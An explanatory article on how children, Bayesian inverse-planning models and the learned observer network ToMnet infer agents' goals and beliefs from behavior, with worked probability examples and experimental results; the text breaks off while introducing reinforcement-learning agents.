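# Inferring goals from behavior: Bayesian inverse planning and learned theory of mind

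## What it means to attribute a goal to whatever produced some behavior

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting behavior by supposing that whatever produced it pursues a goal. People constantly attribute goals to other people, to animals and sometimes to machines, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to work out how they do it. An observer is the person, program or network that watches some behavior and tries to predict or explain it. The generating process is whatever produces that behavior, which may be an agent that wants something, a mechanism or chance. The observer can't see a goal directly, so it has to choose among explanations, and usually more than one fits.

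### Five toys from a box

A box of toys contains 18% red discs, and the rest are blue flowers. Someone reaches in five times and takes out a disc each time. If they were grabbing blindly, the probability of this would be 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002, which is roughly once in 5,300 attempts. Someone who likes discs would take out five almost every time. A preference for discs therefore explains the draws much better than chance does, even though the person never stated one.

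In the first experiment of *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five toys of one kind from a box. That kind made up 18%, 50% or 100% of the box, depending on the group. The experimenter then laid out three toys (the kind Squirrel had taken, an alternative and a distractor) and asked which one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that children picked the kind Squirrel had taken an average of 1.67 times out of 2 when it made up 18% of the box, 1.29 times at 50%, and 0.96 times at 100%. Random guessing would average 0.67.

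Squirrel did the same thing in all three groups, but the set of toys he passed over differed. Kushnir and colleagues concluded that consistent choices, time spent with the toys and obvious pleasure in them were not enough for children to infer a preference.

In the second experiment, toddlers of about 20 months watched a live adult take five toys of a kind that made up either 18% or 82% of the box. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* reports that the adult played happily with the toys either way, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toys were scarce. Balakrishnan's (2012) *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, in describing a follow-up, gives the ratio of the two kinds as 7 to 31. If that means 38 toys, and the adult puts none back, the chance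 of drawing five rare ones in a row is 7/38 × 6/37 × 5/36 × 4/35 × 3/34, or about 0.00004, which is even lower than 0.18⁵. The chance of drawing five common ones is about a third.

It is less clear how finely children track such proportions. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* reports that three- and four-year-olds performed at chance when they had to use the mixture in a box to judge a sample drawn from it. But only 71% chose correctly in a baseline version that required no reasoning about proportions, so the procedure may have confused them. Still, the toy experiments would give much the same results if children noticed only that a kind of toy was rare.

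### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The reasoning about the box has a standard form, Bayes' rule, and most formal work on goal attribution builds on it. Suppose a child starts out thinking that there is one chance in ten that Squirrel likes discs and nine in ten that he grabs blindly. These starting probabilities are the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed draws if a given explanation is true. For blind grabbing it is 0.0002. For a puppet that likes discs and takes one 19 times out of 20, it is 0.95⁵, about 0.77. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

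$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{h} P(\text{behavior} \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

where *h* runs over all the explanations the observer considers, chance included. The result is the posterior, the probability the observer should give each explanation after seeing the draws. Here the two products are 0.077 and 0.00017, and the posterior for a liking comes to 0.998. Repeating the sum for the other boxes gives the same ordering as the children's choices:

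| Share of discs in the box | Probability of five discs by chance | Posterior for a liking (prior 0.10) | Children's choices of the disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.998 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

In the box that holds only discs, both explanations make five discs certain, so the draws leave the posterior equal to the prior. Even when discs are rare, an observer who initially put the probability that Squirrel likes them below about 1 in 4,100 would still favor blind grabbing after five discs.

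Ruling out chance does not establish a goal. The discs might lie on top of the flowers, or they might be the only toys a puppet's paws can grip. Either mechanism makes five discs about as likely as a preference does, so the conclusion depends on the prior until new evidence, such as what the puppet picks after the box is shaken, helps separate the explanations. Infants seem to favor agents in such cases. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference* summarizes work by Ma and Xu in which infants who could not yet talk expected an intentional agent, not an inanimate object, to cause regular sequences.

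Lucas and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing contrast between liking and chance with a scale. In their model, each option has a utility *u*, which measures how much the chooser values it, and the chooser picks an option with probability proportional to e^*u*. If all the toys have equal utility, the choice is a random draw. A stronger preference makes the preferred kind turn up more often. The prior over preferences is a bell curve centered on zero. With one free parameter, the model came close to the children's averages. It missed slightly on the box of identical toys, where it treats the draws as uninformative but the children chose the disc somewhat more often than guessing would produce. That excess was not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest it arose because Squirrel could have left the box alone. The fit improved when they added one unseen alternative to each choice,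 which makes the inference from an action depend on what the observer thinks the agent could have done instead.

The attribution also depends on what the observer has seen of other people. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik that Lucas and colleagues reanalyze, an adult ate raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked the child for some. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas's group propose that a child weighs two models, one in which everybody shares the same tastes and one in which each person has their own. The child favors the shared-tastes model at first because it is simpler. The flexible model spreads its probability over many patterns of choice that never occur, so it becomes more probable only after the child has seen enough small differences between people. In simulations that gave the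 two models equal priors, more data shifted the preference from the shared-tastes model to the flexible one. The simulations show that a learner could come to attribute personal goals without any change in how it reasons, though they do not prove that children change their minds for this reason.

### Policies, rewards and partial views

Taking a toy from a box is a single choice, but most behavior takes many steps, and an early step may make sense only in light of a later one. The usual formal model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another (the transitions), and numbers for how good or bad each action is for the agent (the rewards). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

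Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an illustration. The state includes the hole, the score and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot, transitions are uncertain because shots go astray, and every stroke carries a penalty of one. In their maze experiments, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the obstacles and the possible goals. The agent can stay put or move in eight directions, and each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal.

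A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning derives a policy from rewards. For example, given the penalty for each move in the maze and the location of the goal, a planner can compute the best route from every square. An observer has the reverse problem of inferring the rewards from some of the actions that a policy produced.

In an MDP the agent sees the whole state. Often an agent's observations reveal only part of the state, and it has to act on a belief about the rest. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) treats both the rewards and the field of view as properties of the agent, not of the world. Two agents in the same grid of walls and objects may value different objects and see different amounts of their surroundings. Because they may see different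 amounts, two agents that want the same object can behave quite differently.

### Modeling behavior and modeling an agent

An observer can predict behavior well by modeling only its regularities. It learns the policy, or some summary of it, without explaining why the policy is what it is. As long as circumstances stay the same, this may work as well as a model that also explains the policy.

A goal and a rule about movement can fit the same behavior but make different predictions when circumstances change. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, showed people a cartoon agent that repeatedly chose one of two objects. "It goes to the left" and "it wants the trumpet" fit such a record equally well. If the objects then trade places, the movement rule predicts that the agent will go left again, while the goal predicts that it will go to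 wherever the trumpet now is. Adults who had seen no evidence to the contrary expected the agent to follow the object. Children aged four to six did so less reliably.

In another version of Liu and Xu's box experiment, the agent took four toys of the rare kind and then, when offered one of each kind, chose the common one. Participants who saw a handful of these episodes became more likely to predict that new agents would also choose the common toy. When asked why it had happened, one adult described a regularity, writing "Every fifth toy they pick the opposite". Another kept the goal-based form of explanation but changed the goal, supposing that the character was weeding out the toys he disliked. Liu and Xu caution that people's explanations are an imperfect guide to how they made their predictions, but the two answers show how the same few events can support either kind of model.

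Modeling a goal is still not enough when the agent is mistaken. The classic demonstration is the Sally-Anne test, which *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted from a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at the beginning.

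Every child in the study answered both control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome pointed to the basket in both rounds. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times. These children were not guessing, because they pointed to the experimenter's pocket in the second round, when the marble ended up there. Baron-Cohen and colleagues took this pattern as evidence of a specific difficulty with theory of mind, the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend.

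The test separates goals from beliefs. Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will look requires both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. An observer that has her goal right but assumes she sees everything will predict that she looks in the box. That observer has treated a POMDP as an MDP. Baker and colleagues similarly describe the goal-only model as the limiting case in which the agent has complete access to its environment and its beliefs match the facts.

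Passing the test is weaker evidence of reasoning about beliefs than it seems, because the rule "people look for things where they left them" gives the right answer without mentioning beliefs. Failing is ambiguous too, since the story may just be hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this second problem, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where it will be in the picture. A photograph can be out of date just as a belief can, but the child doesn't have to reason about what anyone thinks. A child who fails with Sally and succeeds with the photograph probably has trouble with beliefs in particular.

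Attributing goals and beliefs lets an observer predict behavior in situations it has not met, but requires it to weigh more hypotheses and do more computation. Which priors, what data and how much capacity lead an observer to move from modeling the regularities of behavior to modeling an agent behind them? The question applies to AI systems as observers of their own training, because people chose the training tasks for a purpose. A system that models only which tasks tend to come up may act just like one that models the people who set them, until it meets a task where the pattern and the purpose imply different actions.

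There are three main positions on how goal attribution works. Baker and colleagues hold that observers run a model of planning in reverse. Observers rely on the principle of rationality, which is the expectation that agents choose efficient means to their ends given what they believe. Rabinowitz and colleagues hold that a neural network like their ToMnet can learn to model agents from many examples, without a built-in model of planning. In his account of the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that an agent is anything whose behavior we predict best by describing it in terms of goals and beliefs.

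## The view that goals are inferred by inverting a model of rational planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists at MIT, hold that behavior provides too little evidence to reveal a goal unless the observer already assumes that agents act roughly efficiently. Their paper *Bayesian models of human action understanding* gives the example of a woman walking down a street who turns around and starts running the other way. She may have realized she was going the wrong way, remembered something she left behind or seen someone she wants to avoid. Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit what she did, yet onlookers quickly settle on a few likely ones.

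Baker and colleagues compare inferring goals from actions to vision. A flat image is compatible with many three-dimensional scenes, and one family of theories holds that people see the right one by working backwards from knowledge of how scenes produce images. They propose that people understand actions in the same way, which they call inverse planning. Inverse planning is much harder than planning because the observed actions do not determine an answer, so the observer also has to rely on prior knowledge of what agents want and how they pursue it.

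An observer could instead learn from experience what people with a given goal tend to do in each situation. Baker and colleagues object that this takes many observations and that the learned policy no longer applies when the environment changes, for example when a wall is added. An observer that assumes people act efficiently can add the wall to its model of the environment and work out the new route without having seen anyone take it.

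The assumption that people take the easiest route to what they want also lets an observer draw different conclusions from the same movement. In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. For some infants her hands were free, and for others she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. When the infants got the box a week later, most of those who had seen free hands used their own foreheads, while most of the others pressed it with their hands. If the assumption holds, a woman who doesn't use her free hands probably has some reason to use her head, so using her head is part of the goal.

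The account does not depend on where the observer's model of planning comes from. The observer might have a theory that agents act efficiently, or it might imagine being in the agent's situation and use its own planning ability to see which goal would produce the same actions. Baker and colleagues think their models are compatible with either possibility.

### From a goal to actions, and back

The calculation starts from an MDP and a list of candidate goals. For each goal, the observer solves the MDP by computing the total penalty for reaching that goal from every state. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a straight step or for standing still, and √2 for a diagonal step. An algorithm called value iteration starts with an estimate of the total penalty from every square, then repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the neighboring squares until the estimates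 stop changing. The results are used to calculate *Q*, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* for an agent with goal *g*. *Q* is the negative of the sum of the action's penalty and the total penalty for the rest of the journey, so shorter routes have higher values.

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. To allow for lapses, the observer turns the values into probabilities with a softmax function:

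$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the agent picks its actions at random, and as β increases, it picks the best one more reliably. Lucas and colleagues used the same formula for children's toy choices, with utilities in place of *Q* and β fixed at 1.

The product of these probabilities along the observed path is the likelihood, which Bayes' rule combines with the prior probability of each goal:

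$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

To predict the agent's next action, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages, giving more weight to the more probable goals:

$$P(a' \mid s', \text{path}) = \sum_{g} P(a' \mid s', g)\,P(g \mid \text{path})$$

Suppose a corridor has goal A at its left end and goal B at its right, and an agent somewhere between them can step left or right, with a penalty of 1 per step. If the agent wants A and stands *d* steps away, going left gives a total penalty of *d*. Going right first gives *d* + 2, because the agent then has to undo that step. The two totals differ by 2 wherever the agent stands, so at β = 1 an agent that wants A steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881, and an agent that wants B does so with probability 0.119. If the observer starts with even odds, one step to the left raises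 the probability of A to 0.881, and two steps raise it to 0.982. At β = 0.25 the same steps raise it to only 0.622 and 0.731, because an agent this erratic often steps away from its goal.

The prior matters most at the start. At β = 1, an observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would still favor B after one step, when the probability of A would be 0.451, but would favor A after the second, when it would be 0.858.

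After starting with even odds on the two goals and seeing one step left, the observer assigns a probability of 0.79 to another step left (0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119). If the two goals then swapped places, the observer would assign 0.79 to a step right by the same calculation.

These figures use *Q* values calculated from the shortest remaining path, as Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues do in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024). In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe instead have the agent allow for its own future lapses when it estimates the cost of a journey. This changes the numbers but not the method. In both versions, the observer has to infer the goal and β together, because a detour can mean an unusual goal or a careless agent. Whether behavior could ever determine both is a separate question.

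### Fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

The explanations the observer can reach depend on its goal prior. Baker and colleagues compared three families of priors, M1, M2 and M3.

M1 assumes that the agent has one goal and pursues it until reaching it. It can therefore explain the woman's turning around only as erratic behavior, represented by a low β.

In M2 the goal can change after any action, with a probability the researchers write as γ, so she may have changed her mind. M3 allows for subgoals on the way to the final goal, with a probability κ. Perhaps she had a letter to drop off and has now done it. If γ or κ is zero, the model reduces to M1. (The 2007 paper has the labels M2 and M3 the other way around.)

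They also tested a shortcut, H, which uses only the agent's last movement and treats whatever the agent just moved toward as its probable goal. H is the limiting case of M2 where γ = 1, meaning that the agent picks a new goal after every action and its earlier steps carry no information about its current goal.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor takes three steps left and then two right. With β = 1, and with M2 giving the agent a one-in-four chance of redrawing its goal at random after each step, the probability of A develops as follows:

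| Steps so far | M1 | M2 (γ = 0.25) | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three left | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.881 |
| Three left, one right | 0.982 | 0.448 | 0.119 |
| Three left, two right | 0.881 | 0.104 | 0.119 |

M1 in effect counts steps left minus steps right, so it still favors A at the end. H switches to B at the first step back. M2 favors neither goal after that step, because a single step could be a mistake, but favors B after the second. M3 could explain the same path as a trip to B with a stop at the turning point.

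Explaining a path by subgoals is risky because a long enough list of them fits any path. If someone wobbles on the way home from work, an observer could suppose that they had a subgoal at every wobble. Baker and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference guards against this through an effect known as the Bayesian Occam's razor. A hypothesis that could have taken many forms must divide its prior probability among them, so each form starts with very little.

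If an observer thinks an agent has a 50% chance of having one subgoal, which is equally likely to be any of 100 squares, each possible subgoal has a prior probability of 0.005, against 0.5 for no subgoal. The odds against any particular subgoal are therefore 100 to 1. At β = 1, a path that goes two steps out of its way is roughly e², or 7.4, times more probable if the agent meant to visit the square where the path bends than if it had no subgoal. This is far too little to overcome the prior odds, so the observer should attribute the detour to chance. If the agent makes the same detour on three separate trips, the factor becomes e⁶, about 400, and the odds favor the subgoal by 4 to 1. A single trip with a six-step detour would have the same effect. A second subgoal could also be any of 100 squares, so it takes about five more wasted steps to offset its low prior probability, unless the observer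 already expected several errands. A subgoal on the direct route doesn't make the path any more probable, so the odds against it stay at 100 to 1.

An agent's goal is also easier to infer when we see the agent start from several places. If someone passes the same shop on the way home from the office, the doctor's and a meeting across town, they are probably going there on purpose, especially if the shop is well off the shortest routes.

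The same reasoning can select the kind of goal to look for. For each of their experiments, Baker and colleagues computed the probability of all the paths under each model. In the first, agents headed for one of three marked goals, and M2 had the highest log probability at −641.9, followed by M3 at −651.6, M1 at −773.6 and H at −778.5. In the third, several agents kept passing through the same midpoint from different starting positions, and M3 had a higher log probability than M2 (−236.5 versus −294.3). In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also best matched people's judgments about them.

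Baker and colleagues suggest that a similar calculation could determine whether a moving thing is an agent, by comparing goal-based models with models of inanimate motion. Their participants never had to make that decision because the instructions told them they were watching intelligent aliens, and the models also assumed that the moving things were agents.

### What the agent will pay and what it believes

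In M1 the agent heads for its goal however far away it is, so the path shows which goal the agent has but not how much the agent wants it. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people expect others to choose whatever offers the highest utility, where utility is reward minus cost.

If an agent in the corridor is two steps from B and six from A, its utility is the reward of B minus 2 for going to B and the reward of A minus 6 for going to A. If it walks to A and this was the better option, A must be worth at least 4 more to it than B. With a softmax at β = 1, an agent that liked the two equally would walk to A less than 2% of the time. Had the agent gone to B, the observer would have learned only that A is not worth over 4 more, which could be true even if the agent prefers A. Choices that take more effort than the alternative reveal the most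 about preferences. If the agent stays where it is, it may not want either goal or may find walking too tiring, and the observer needs separate evidence about how much each step lowers that agent's utility.

An agent can also be wrong about the world. To infer beliefs as well as goals, the method replaces the MDP with a POMDP, so that each hypothesis includes both a goal and a belief about the environment. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) adds inferences about what the agent perceives.

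An action is weaker evidence of a goal when the agent may have false beliefs, because a false belief could also explain the action. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the agent in the corridor has the two ends mixed up. A step to the left now means either that it wants A, or that it wants B and expects to find B on the left. At β = 1, one step gives A a probability of 0.805 instead of 0.881, and further steps can never raise it above 0.9. To be more certain than that, the observer needs to know what the agent can see. If B is in plain view to the right and the agent keeps walking left, confusion is no longer a good explanation.

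The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) modeled people looking for an exit of a particular color in a maze with four exits whose colors were hidden until the player had a clear view of them. Four colors can be arranged in 24 ways, few enough for a program to check one by one. But a player who can't see the maze might also have any belief about where the walls are, and a grid of 13 by 20 squares has 2²⁶⁰ (about 10⁷⁸) possible arrangements. Pöppel and Kopp reduced these to two cases, in which the player either knows the maze or treats every unseen square as open, a simplification they took from robotics.

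### Agents that plan badly

A softmax agent knows the value of every action but sometimes fails to pick the best one, whereas people often make mistakes earlier, while they are planning. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use a puzzle in which an agent has to get through locked doors to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent uses a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. An observer can still tell that the agent was after the blue gem, but a method that assumes agents only attempt what they can achieve would rule that goal out.

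In this model, the agent draws a random limit on how many states it will examine, searches up to that limit, and heads toward the most promising state it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of this partial plan or when something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random, so two agents with the same goal can make different plans, some of which lead to dead ends.

An algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers goals by keeping a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and the partial plan an agent might have made for it. When the agent takes a new action, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to the guesses that fit what happened, and can replace those that fit badly. It can also bring back a discarded goal if the agent starts to approach it. Because the algorithm models the agent as planning only a little at a time,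 it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a more traditional observer, which uses value iteration to compute a softmax policy for each goal. The table shows the share of problems in which each ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | True goal first: bounded planner | True goal first: softmax | Seconds per step: bounded planner | Seconds per step: softmax |
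|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

Most of this gap reflects computation, not a better theory of agents. The taxi task has only 125 states, and there the softmax observer was both faster and more accurate by this point in the path. The gem puzzle has about 100,000 states and the server task about 10³⁰. Value iteration did not finish on these two, and the softmax observer did no better than chance. When the researchers gave it the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which states the agent would visit, it ranked the true goal first in 80%, 96% and 100% of the three larger tasks, more often than the bounded planner did. The bounded planner still assigned the true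 goal a higher probability, which in the server task, for example, averaged 0.87, against 0.53 for the softmax observer.

The test also favored the bounded planner in one respect, because its own planning model, with the same settings, had generated the inefficient paths. But the planner also did reasonably well on paths from five human volunteers, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time with the blocks.

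### Goals that are not on a list

All of these observers choose from a short list of goals that a researcher wrote down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dropped the list in their 2024 version of the block task, where an agent may be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks allow. With 9 to 11 blocks, there are about 150 to 800 such words. Exact inference requires computation proportional to the number of goals times the planning budget for each step times the number of steps. This grows linearly with the number of goals, but the number of goals can grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

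Their solution is to generate possible goals from the partial result. A small statistical model of English spelling completes the letters stacked so far, much as a phone does, and inverse planning then checks the suggestions. If the agent has put "i" on top of "nk", the model suggests "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of "p", the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but an agent that wanted to spell it would not have buried the "p". The algorithm therefore rejects "pink" and tries other words.

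The algorithm divides each suggestion's weight by the probability that the spelling model would propose that word. Without this correction, common words would be favored twice, once because the spelling model suggests them often and again because the prior gives them higher probability.

Checking the suggestions with inverse planning clearly helps when they are poor. One crude version of the spelling model completes any tower on the table, whether or not the agent has just touched it. On its own, this version gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07, and adding inverse planning as a filter raised that to between 0.12 and 0.16. The best versions reached about 0.18, which shows how hard the task is when the goal can be any word. The method also depends on goals having recognizable parts, so spelling suits it unusually well. The researchers suggest that language models could supply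 similar knowledge of which subgoals go together in other domains.

Many human goals are not end states. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket parking lot. A snapshot of the lot can't show whether he has succeeded, because success depends on where he has parked before. They represent such a goal as a short program that reads a record of behavior, tracks progress, and returns a score.

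To find out what these goals look like, they asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Half of the distinct structures in the programs appeared only once, but the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences. People also avoided certain goals. None of the games involved stacking balls, for example, though a few involved throwing blocks. A goal prior should capture regularities like these because they make some goals far more likely than others before anyone acts.

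Davidson and colleagues used the games to train a generator of new ones. Human judges gave the generated games similar ratings to the real ones when they resembled a game a participant had made, and rated them as less human-like when they didn't. The researchers propose using goal programs as the prior in a Bayesian theory of mind, but did not test this in the paper. The generator scores how human each program looks, and using it as a prior would require turning those scores into probabilities. An observer would also need to plan for each program it considered, which is harder than finding a route to a square. A follow-up paper, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), studies goals that people create in a physics game.

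### Settling for a good enough model

Limiting the agent's planning and letting the situation suggest goals both reduce the computation that a single elaborate model requires. Pöppel and Kopp instead keep several simple models and use one at a time. They call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best.

The data are 687 paths from 122 people moving through mazes. Each player was to complete six mazes, two in each of three situations. In one situation the player saw the whole maze and the right exit, in another the whole maze but not which exit was right, and in the third the exit but only the nearest part of the maze. Each situation has a simple model that leaves out the other kinds of uncertainty. The switching observer starts with the simplest, which assumes that the player knows everything the observer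 knows. It adds up how surprising the player's moves are under that model. When the total passes a threshold, it adopts whichever simple model best explains the path so far and raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't keep switching models.

Pöppel and Kopp scored each observer's predictions of the players' moves by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The switching observer averaged 34.2, while a full model of all the uncertainties at once averaged 43.7. The switching observer was also nearly 13 times faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds compared with 33.2. But when players did not know which exit was theirs, the two had almost the same average score.

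The full model's result is weaker evidence against considering every possibility than it seems. When players could see everything, the full model scored 29.1 and the simplest model scored 13.8, where lower is better. An exact Bayesian observer that gave equal weight to the 24 exit arrangements and the two states of knowledge about the walls would average over 48 combinations, one of which is the simplest model. Its score could therefore exceed the simplest model's by at most the natural logarithm of 48, or about 3.9. The rest of the gap must come from approximations in the full model. It treats the goal, the beliefs about exits and the knowledge of the maze as independent, and it updates the beliefs about exits only from what the player could see, ignoring which way the player went.

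The speed advantage does not depend on that comparison, and it raises the possibility that an observer should sometimes skip inverse planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues analyzed this tradeoff for the block task by subtracting a penalty for computation from the reward for a correct guess. Checking each suggested word against the agent's actions was worthwhile over a large range of penalties. Once the penalty for a check was large enough relative to the reward, an observer did better to complete the word without checking it.

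## The view that an observer can learn to model agents from examples

Inverse planning requires someone to write a model of how agents plan. Rabinowitz and colleagues hold that this is unnecessary, because a neural network trained to predict the behavior of many different agents will learn what they have in common and how to distinguish them after a few observations. In 2018 they tested this idea with a network called ToMnet, which became the starting point for many later observer models that learn from examples.

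Baker and colleagues had objected that a learned policy stops working when the environment changes, for example when someone adds a wall. ToMnet's training partly addresses this objection. Each episode takes place in a newly generated maze, so the network can't memorize routes and has to learn how an agent's route depends on the walls. However, it gets practice only with the kinds of change that its training includes.

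Rabinowitz and colleagues also wanted an observer fast enough to use while an agent is acting. For each new case, inverse planning computes what an agent with each possible goal would do. ToMnet instead uses amortized inference, which trains a network to output conclusions directly. Most of the computation happens during training, and each prediction afterward takes a single pass through the network.

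### How ToMnet learns about an agent

The training method is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related problems so that it can solve a new one from little data. Each of ToMnet's training problems involves a different agent. The network receives recordings of that agent's past episodes in several gridworlds and predicts what the agent will do in another gridworld, sometimes after also receiving the beginning of the new episode. ToMnet's input includes the whole grid and every move, but never the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

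ToMnet has three parts, which train together:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\text{past episode}_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\text{current episode so far},\, e_{\text{char}})$$

$$\text{predictions} = h(\text{current state},\, e_{\text{char}},\, e_{\text{mental}})$$

The character net, *f*, turns each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors to form the character embedding, which summarizes what ToMnet has learned about the agent. The mental-state net, *g*, summarizes the current episode, in which the agent may have seen or done something that affects its next move. The prediction net, *h*, combines both summaries with the current state of the grid.

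In most of the experiments, ToMnet makes three predictions. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action and for whether the agent will end up taking each object. It also predicts the "successor representation", a map of where the agent will spend the rest of the episode, with earlier moments counting more than later ones. A prediction's penalty is larger when ToMnet gave less probability to what the agent did. Training adjusts the weights of all three nets to reduce the total penalty.

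ToMnet's weights do not change after training. They act as a prior, containing what it has learned about agents in general. The two embeddings store what it has learned about the particular agent it is observing.

### Random agents

The first experiment used agents that had no goals. Each agent had a fixed probability of going up, down, left or right or staying put, regardless of what was in the grid. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly an agent spreads its choices. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent repeats a single action, and at α = 3 most agents mix several. The researchers called agents with the same α a species, and trained each ToMnet on 1,000 agents from one species. The network saw up to ten single actions by an agent and then predicted another.

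This problem has an exact Bayesian solution. If an agent has taken a certain action *n* times out of *N*, the probability that its next action is the same is (*n* + α)/(*N* + 5α). Before any observations, this probability is 0.2 for both species. After one step to the left, the probability of another is 0.96 for the species with α = 0.01 but only 0.25 for the one with α = 3. After five steps to the left, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet's predictions came close to these exact solutions, although it was given neither the formula nor the value of α.

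ToMnet's predictions were worse for unfamiliar species. An observer with a prior suited to α = 0.01 gives a probability of 0.96 to an agent repeating its action, but agents from the α = 3 species do so only a quarter of the time. ToMnet's errors on such agents were close to those of an exact Bayesian observer with the wrong prior.

The researchers also trained a ToMnet on both species together, so it had to infer which species an agent belonged to. If the two are equally common, two identical actions make the odds nearly 4 to 1 that the agent is from the α = 0.01 species, and two different actions make them about 20 to 1 that it is from the other. ToMnet learned to adjust its predictions accordingly.

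### Agents that plan

The agents in the second experiment did have goals. Each grid had 11 by 11 squares, up to four randomly placed walls, and four objects. An agent usually valued one object far more than the others and received a penalty of 0.01 for each move. It planned its route with value iteration. Baker and colleagues use this algorithm inside their observer, but the observer in this experiment did not have it.

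After seeing one complete path, ToMnet could predict where the same agent would go in a new maze. In a harder version, it saw only single moves from up to ten mazes, and its predictions improved as it saw more moves. Even with none, it did better than chance because all the agents shared some behavior, such as moving out of corners and taking an object if it was the only one they could reach.

The researchers raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which made these agents generally go to the closest object. ToMnet learned to tell the two kinds of agent apart from a single path. If an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange object from anywhere in the next maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearby. This follows the logic of the naïve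 utility calculus, in which a choice that takes extra effort reveals more about what the agent wants.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the third experiment were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. To get the full reward, an agent had to visit a subgoal and then take its preferred object. One species of agent was blind but had a memory, another could see a 5 × 5 window around itself but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory.

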